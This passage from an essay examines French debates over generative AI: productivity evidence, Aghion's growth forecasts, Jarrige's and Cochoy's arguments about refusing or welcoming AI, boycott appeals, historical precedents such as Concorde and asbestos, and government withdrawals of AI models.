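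The early effects on office workers in general were small. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danes in eleven occupations, including journalists and clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their working time. By the end of 2024, the economists could rule out effects on pay or hours larger than 1 per cent. About 8 per cent of the workers had new tasks because of AI; some teachers, for example, had to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework. Carbonell describes this sort of job, but at this scale it does not amount to a general degradation of work.

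These results are about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. AI agents can now complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so employers may have less need for a human to correct each step. If firms start to dismiss the people who make those corrections too, Carbonell will have been wrong that the jobs would survive, though right about who controls the technology. His thesis would also be in doubt if people who work with AI kept their pay and their freedom to decide how to do their jobs, especially in places without strong unions.

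### The promised productivity boom

Aghion's case depends on growth. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission calculates that AI could double France's annual growth and add €250 to €420 billion to GDP after ten years, though it expects this effect to end once the whole economy has adopted AI. Aghion and Simon Bunel used the arrival of electricity and of computers as models to estimate that AI would raise productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. This is much higher than the estimate by Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate, though Aghion says the two are in the same "ballpark". Over ten years Aghion's range compounds to about 8 to 14 per cent, while Acemoglu expects GDP to rise by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent in total.

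Aghion and his colleagues also compared similar French companies and found that those that automated went on to employ more people, because cheaper or better products brought in more customers. This is the compensation argument applied to a single company. But some of the new customers may have left a rival that then had to cut jobs, and those cuts would make automation look even better in a comparison between firms. To show that workers as a whole gain, Aghion needs figures for entire industries or countries.

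Aghion also argues that AI may speed up the discovery of new ideas, and so raise growth permanently. He cites a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, in which researchers with an AI tool discovered 44 per cent more materials. Six weeks before Aghion's article appeared in July 2025, MIT had announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that the study should be withdrawn. The university had "no confidence" in the data, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. The study also reported that the scientists had become less happy in their work, so critics of AI cannot rely on that finding either. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are much better evidence that AI can produce new ideas, though they have not yet had a visible effect on any country's national accounts.

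Other French economists also differ in how confident they are about AI. Cherbonnier (2024), in *AI*, thought the technology seemed to be proving the optimists right about innovation, after decades in which computers had barely raised measured productivity. Cette and Chaney (2025) write of "great uncertainties" about how much AI will add.

The studies of individual workers are inconclusive. The 14 per cent gain was among support agents at one company, while Danish workers in eleven occupations reported saving only about 3 per cent of their time. Aghion himself writes that it is too early to quantify AI's effect on productivity and growth.

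He also expects a delay before the gains appear. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and in INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?* he says growth depends on how fast competition policy, education and investment adapt. This is reasonable, but he could use it to excuse almost any disappointing year. The commission's ten-year horizon is more useful because it sets a deadline of 2034. If French productivity growth has not clearly risen by then in the industries that adopted AI most, the promise will have failed. A strong rise would count against Jarrige's suspicion that economists are repeating an old story about progress, although it would not show who received the money.

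Aghion has made a testable claim on that last point. In his model with Ben Jones and Chad Jones, firms can automate many jobs without reducing labour's share of income, because the tasks that still need people become more valuable. In the United States that share has declined since the early 2000s, long before ChatGPT, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. But if the share falls fastest in the industries that use AI most, Aghion will have to explain why the gains he promised went to the owners of the machines.

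## Can a society refuse AI? Jarrige's call for democratic choice and its critics

Jarrige thinks French citizens should be able to choose to do without some AI, even if it makes the country richer. Others think refusing AI is a mistake. Franck Cochoy, a sociologist of markets and marketing at the University of Toulouse, argued in "Pour l'antiluddisme" (For anti-Luddism), a June 2025 article in *AOC*, that people should welcome AI among them.

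### Cochoy's case for a welcome

Cochoy follows the neuroscientist Anil Seth in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach goals in a wide range of environments. Many animals have that capacity, and Cochoy thinks machines increasingly have it too. In his view, people who insist that AI's intelligence is a lesser kind are defending the privilege of their own species, and he compares Luddism to racism and sexism. He proposes an "open but prudent" welcome for intelligent machines in a democracy. In *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, Bonanni (2025) quotes these passages to attack them.

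A translator who has lost half her income may find the comparison insulting, but the argument behind it is serious. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so we judge each other's intelligence by what we say and do. People who wanted to exclude women or colonised peoples often raised the standard when a member of those groups met it. AI sceptics have also moved their standard, from chess to conversation to original mathematics. If a machine passed every test we apply to each other, anyone who still denied its intelligence would need a better reason than that it is a machine.

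Bonanni, an essayist who wants to abolish capitalism along with its technology, replies that "intelligence" has at least four meanings: a stock of knowledge, the ability to understand, the ability to act effectively, and the ability to live in a considerate relationship with one's surroundings. Seth's definition covers only effective action. Bonanni also says that computers can answer "how?" but never "why?". That claim is now hard to defend, because AI produces new mathematical proofs, and a proof shows why a statement is true. He is more persuasive on ownership when he writes that particular companies and public laboratories, not "humanity", develop AI.

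Cochoy's conclusion would not follow even if he were right about machine minds. A society that recognised AI as a fellow intelligence would have to ask whether a company may own it, copy it and run it day and night without pay, so the comparison with racism would be a reason to restrict the use of AI. The translator who objects to her new rate is also making no claim about whether the software thinks.

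Jarrige dismisses Cochoy's arguments in one sentence and a footnote. He calls them strange and "particularly abstract", and says they are far removed from Carbonell's study of actual workplaces. An abstract argument can still be correct, but Jarrige has a point about relevance, because he wants to know what an employer will do with the machine, while Cochoy asks what the machine is.

### Who would decide

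Bonanni mocks Cochoy's prudent and democratic welcome by asking whether anyone has ever recommended a reckless and undemocratic one. Someone could make the same joke about Jarrige, since hardly anybody claims to oppose democratic choice. To make the phrase meaningful, he would have to say who should decide what, and by what procedure.

Jarrige says little about any of this. In the November essay, he reports with approval Carbonell's call for democratic control over production, the organisation of work and innovation. He recommends slowing down and choosing "gentle" technologies in the conclusion of *Technocritiques*. Mabi regrets that Jarrige leaves out how a society would make such a choice.

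Mabi adds that the existing French procedures have all proved fragile. The Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre helped to wreck a debate on nanotechnology held in 2009 and 2010 by the Commission nationale du débat public, a state body that organises hearings on large projects. In 2013 protesters prevented the commission's meetings on a burial site for nuclear waste. According to Mabi, Jarrige thinks such groups do useful work because they separate the idea of progress from technical change. Jarrige therefore sides with people who broke up the official debates but does not propose a replacement.

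Jarrige thinks "consensus conferences" restrain criticism by fixing the terms of discussion in advance, according to *À vos ordres Général Ludd ?*, Contretemps' review of *Technocritiques*. The permanent debates that Aghion's commission proposed fit that description because they were meant to encourage people to adopt AI, and participants have a choice only if they can also reject it.

Austrians had such a choice in November 1978, when 50.5 per cent of voters refused to let a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf start up, and it never ran. But that vote concerned a single plant. A referendum on "AI" would cover spam filters, cancer scans and chatbots in primary schools, and a voter could sensibly want some of these and not others.

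France also has a procedure for the workplace, the setting to which Jarrige's history of negotiation points. Employers with at least fifty staff must consult elected staff representatives before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools it had begun testing before the consultation was over. Representatives can delay a tool in this way and pay an expert to examine it, but they cannot veto it. Carbonell's democratic control would need something like a veto, and neither he nor Jarrige, in the essay, says who would hold it.

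Contretemps' reviewer makes the more basic objection that when Jarrige writes that "we" have relied on machines and that "we" could give up the paths that lead nowhere, most people never made the first decision and have no power to make the second. The reviewer thinks the owners of capital dominate workers, and that machines are only one of the means they use. If so, oppressed groups should demand access to technology and collective control of it. Women, for example, have had to fight for access to technology, including reproductive technology, more often than they have had to refuse it.

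The objection to "we" is a good one, and Jarrige had partly answered it by 2025, when he endorsed a book that describes AI as a tool in the hands of companies. The alternative, collective control, is also incomplete. It would change who gains from a machine, but a data centre owned by its workers would use as much electricity as one owned by Microsoft.

Hubert Guillaud, a journalist who writes about digital technology, also thinks the dispute is about class. In *IA : un conflit de classe*, Guillaud (2026) says that the AI supporters he meets come almost entirely from the highest occupational groups, while opponents seem to come from elsewhere. This is an impression rather than a survey finding, and he admits that his reading of the world can be a little binary. If he is right, the people who choose AI for an organisation are seldom those whose jobs it will change most.

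Critics of technology disagree about how to respond. The sociologist Irénée Régnauld, who co-founded a technocritical association, published *La sommation technologique* in 2026. In *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, Guillaud (2026) praises him for rejecting the simplifications of both camps, including opponents' drift into moralism, and for wanting criticism that is democratic and tied to particular situations. The historians Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026) answered Régnauld with *Qu’est-ce que la technocritique ?* in *Terrestres*, which Jarrige helps to edit. They want to bring the discussion back to the material side of technology.

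### Letters and boycotts

Jarrige ends his essay by asking how to organise resistance, and he mentions two efforts. French associations were calling for "digital de-escalation" and the refusal of AI ahead of the March 2026 municipal elections. Academics in the Netherlands had published an open letter against the uncritical adoption of AI in universities.

A French town council can act on part of the first demand, because it equips the primary schools, buys software for its own staff and has a say in what companies build. But a month after the elections, Parliament reduced local power over the largest installations. Maraninchi (2026), in *Peut-on utiliser les IA génératives (IAg) dans l'enseignement supérieur et la recherche ?*, points to a law of April 2026 that lets the government declare a data centre a project of major national interest. This speeds up the permits, which often take five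 to seven years, and sometimes overrides local officials. A council elected on a promise of de-escalation could therefore keep chatbots out of its schools but be unable to block a data centre.

In the Dutch letter, the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij and their co-authors asked universities to keep AI out of their software and ban it from students' assignments. In September 2025 they expanded their case into a long position paper. The paper gave opponents elsewhere a fuller argument, but universities remain free to keep buying AI licences.

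Appeals multiplied in France after Jarrige's essay. The manifesto of conscientious objection came out later that November. In June 2026 nearly 150 public figures, including the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux and the comics artist Enki Bilal, called for a boycott of generative AI, according to Clubic's *Près de 150 personnalités appellent au boycott de l'IA générative* (2026). In November 2026 several hundred scientists asked for a boycott of generative AI in doctoral theses. La Relève et La Peste's *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l’IA générative* (2026) quotes their complaint that AI is already writing and reviewing scientific articles. All three demands go further than Jarrige's essay, which proposes no boycott.

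The June signatories feared for millions of jobs and for young people's ability to think. They also objected that data centres take clean electricity that other industries need to replace fossil fuels. Carbon (2026), in *Quand les gauchistes veulent boycotter l’intelligence artificielle !*, mocks them as compulsive petitioners and says the precautionary principle is the greatest brake on innovation. His warning against curbing AI in France alone resembles Aghion's argument about competition.

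A more practical objection is that a boycott may not work. Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) points out that businesses also deploy AI, and suggests that law and regulation may be better tools. More than a billion people use AI, so if a million French users gave it up, the industry would lose at most 0.1 per cent of its users. An employee also cannot easily boycott a program that her employer has installed. But the signatories wanted people to abstain only until lawmakers set limits, so they too wanted legislation. The appeal about theses is better designed, because a doctoral school can make a rule for all its students, and a thesis is supposed to show what the candidate can do.

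Two critics of such appeals share some of the signatories' worries. *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?* (Bortzmeyer, 2025) responds to Hiatus, a coalition that attacked AI before the Paris summit of February 2025. Bortzmeyer usually agrees with its member organisations, but he thinks that they, like AI's promoters, give AI too large a role. He says that "AI" is mainly a marketing term and that the harms they describe are those of digital technology in general. He argues that governments were already damaging public services by moving them online, and cites a report by France's rights ombudsman on how the website where foreigners apply for residence permits left many people unable to exercise their rights.

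This objection is stronger against Hiatus than against Jarrige, who writes that AI "in the strict sense does not exist" and that the term covers several competing techniques. Jarrige also follows Carbonell in treating AI as an extension of Taylorism. Still, Bortzmeyer's example matters for anyone who wants to refuse AI, because a ban on chatbots would not help an applicant who cannot get past an online form, whereas a right to see an official would.

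Benoît Labourdette, who runs creative workshops with AI, thinks that people who refuse AI give up influence over it. In *The Dead End of Digital Conscientious Objection*, Labourdette (2025) tells the academics who signed the manifesto that they cannot avoid a technology that already processes their files and guides their cars. He argues that people learn what a tool does by making things with it, and that those who withdraw leave AI to merchants with no ethical concerns. He recommends open-source models that people can run on their own computers.

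He is right that people learn about a technology by using it, as Jarrige's machine-breakers show. But a conscientious objector to military service also lives in a country with an army, and nobody thinks this makes the objection meaningless. Knowing a technology well also doesn't necessarily give people influence over how it is used. Translators correct machine output all day and understand its faults better than most executives do, but this hasn't let them set their rates of pay.

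### Concorde, asbestos and the telephone box

Jarrige cites abandoned technologies as evidence that societies can do more than sign petitions. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and only Air France and British Airways operated it regularly. It used a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. After a crash near Paris killed 113 people in 2000, the airlines could not attract enough passengers to cover maintenance costs. They retired about a dozen aircraft, which ended supersonic passenger travel.

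No two companies could end AI like that, because competitors would take over their customers and some models can't be withdrawn. Sebastian Raschka notes in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep using the model even if Moonshot closes.

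Concorde's American rival is a better precedent for Jarrige because elected politicians rejected a prestigious technology before it had flown. In 1971, after a public campaign about noise and cost, Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, and the company cancelled it. Congress had this power because Boeing needed public money, whereas AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers.

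Asbestos resembles AI in being cheap, useful and widespread. A French labour inspector reported deaths among asbestos workers in 1906, but France did not ban the material until 1997. A Senate inquiry later attributed about 35,000 deaths between 1965 and 1995 to asbestos. For years towards the end of that period, an industry-financed committee of industrialists, trade unionists, doctors and civil servants advised that people could use asbestos safely under controls. The committee is a warning for anyone designing a democratic procedure for AI, because it included all the interested parties and the result was delay.

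The asbestos ban also shows that one country can give up a material while others, such as Russia and China, go on using it. But builders had substitutes, and doctors could trace mesothelioma, a cancer, to asbestos. The harms that critics attribute to AI are more varied and harder to prove, and in most offices the substitute for AI is paid workers, on whom employers hope to spend less.

France's telephone boxes are the weakest of the three examples, since mobile phones replaced them and they therefore don't show that a society can refuse a newer technology. But the law kept the boxes in place for years after they stopped making money, until a 2015 reform that Macron promoted as economy minister ended the obligation. Parliament could protect staffed counters in the same way, for people who cannot or will not deal with a machine.

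These cases suggest that any country is unlikely to be able to remove AI altogether, but refusing a particular use is much easier. Since February 2025, a European Union law adopted by elected governments and the European Parliament has prohibited employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Some employers may break the rule in secret, but it gives employees grounds for legal action.

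### The withdrawal of June 2026

Governments can also stop a model that is already in use. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after action by the country's data protection authority. It then restored the service with more information about privacy and a check on users' ages. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

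A political decision thus kept two of the world's most capable AI systems off the market for nineteen days. This weakens the claim that nobody can stop AI, though the measure was narrow and people could turn to other suppliers. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) describes what is in practice a licensing system.

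Officials made this decision without a public debate, and French users had no say in the withdrawal or the return, so it was not the sort of choice Jarrige has in mind. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework", The Information, November 2026).

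Maraninchi, a computer scientist in Grenoble who worked for over 25 years on the safety of critical embedded systems, suggests what a more open procedure might examine. Drawing on that work, she asks who evaluates a generative AI system, how anyone can specify in advance what it should do, and who checks that it does it. She says the burden of proof lies with the seller. She argues that universities should use no generative AI in research, teaching or administration, and she openly presents her talk as a case for the prosecution. But people who like AI much more than she does could accept her rule about proof. A parliament could debate the rule in public and apply it first to systems bought for schools, hospitals and benefit offices, which the state can refuse without Washington's permission.
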